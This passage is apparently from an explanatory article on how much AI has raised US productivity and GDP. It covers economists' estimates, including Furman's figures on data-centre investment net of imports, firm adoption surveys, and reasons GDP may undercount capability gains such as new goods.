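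Imas reads the data more favourably. In early versions of *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he wrote that the gains researchers had measured among individual workers were not yet visible in national statistics. After a large upward revision, he wrote in March 2026 that he could see signs of them.

The economist Jason Furman takes a middle position in an interview with Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). He guesses that AI has added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, similar to what Hulten's formula gives with the mid-2026 readings. He expects productivity growth of about 2.5 percent a year, not 10. In the same article, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD argues that even this is too generous. He calculates that the gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, which has since fallen.

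Surveys of firms help explain why the effect is still small. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, many of them for only a few tasks. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, describe adoption among the firms they surveyed as widespread but shallow. Executives reported larger productivity gains than the firms' own figures showed. Furman thinks perhaps a tenth of firms have learned to use AI well. Most have hardly started, and some are less productive for now because they pay people to work out how to use it.

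### What building data centres adds

AI has had a more visible effect through spending. Data centres and their equipment now cost about 2.5 percent of American GDP a year, or roughly $840 billion. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how large GDP would have been without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending above its earlier trend had reached 1.3 percent of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

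The main reason is imports. GDP counts what a country produces, so when an American company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, investment rises by $30,000 and net exports fall by the same amount. Furman assumes that companies import 75 percent of the extra equipment and buildings, which leaves a quarter of the 1.3 percent, or about 0.3 percent. Adding the extra spending encouraged by rising share prices brings the total to 0.6 percent.

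The boom has also displaced other investment. Extra demand in an economy near full employment pushes up interest rates, which discourages projects such as housing. Private investment in everything except computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Higher interest rates are probably not the only cause.

These results look very different from Furman's earlier calculation, reported by Fortune (2025), that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025. That figure added up spending without subtracting the imports it paid for, and it did not account for what would have happened without the investment. Furman noted that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other sectors would have grown more.

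Estimates that allow for imports still vary. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports a calculation by three Federal Reserve economists for the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent. They estimate that AI investment contributed about 0.73 percentage points of that growth, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. Their definition of AI investment is broader than Furman's and includes software and power supply. Furman warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses to any change, so his own figure may be too low.

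None of these estimates measures what the data centres will eventually produce. Furman's simulation includes only the demand they create, not any increase in what workers can do with AI. He estimates that growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year if the spending stopped and AI share prices lost their gains.

### How GDP can miss a leap in capability

An AI system can become far more capable without any immediate change in GDP, because GDP measures production at market prices. In 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. National accounts value research mainly by what it costs, so a proof adds little more to GDP than what was spent on salaries and computing to produce it. The proof might eventually lead to better engineering, but only after people find uses for it.

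Price increases are also hard to interpret. Suppose a firm charges $20 a month for a program, adds an AI assistant and raises the price to $24. Real output rises by 20 percent if statisticians attribute the whole increase to better quality, but does not rise at all if they count it as inflation. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen recently and that new AI features may be part of the reason, so some of AI's benefits could be showing up in the statistics as inflation.

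GDP also leaves out much of what people do with AI. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday or understand a medical result may save hours, but the national accounts record only the subscription, if there is one. GDP can even fall if the person would otherwise have paid a travel agent.

Entirely new products cause a deeper measurement problem. Statisticians calculate growth by comparing the quantities people buy this year with those they bought last year. A product that did not exist last year has no growth rate, so its arrival adds little to measured growth, however much it improves people's lives. If machines kept inventing goods that people preferred to the old ones, living standards could rise very quickly while GDP growth stayed modest. Trammell (2025) therefore argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* that theory alone cannot determine what full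 automation would do to GDP growth.

Measurement problems could easily hide a gain of half a percent. They are a much less convincing explanation for missing growth if machines are supposed to be multiplying the output of ordinary goods such as houses, cars and electricity, which statisticians already count.
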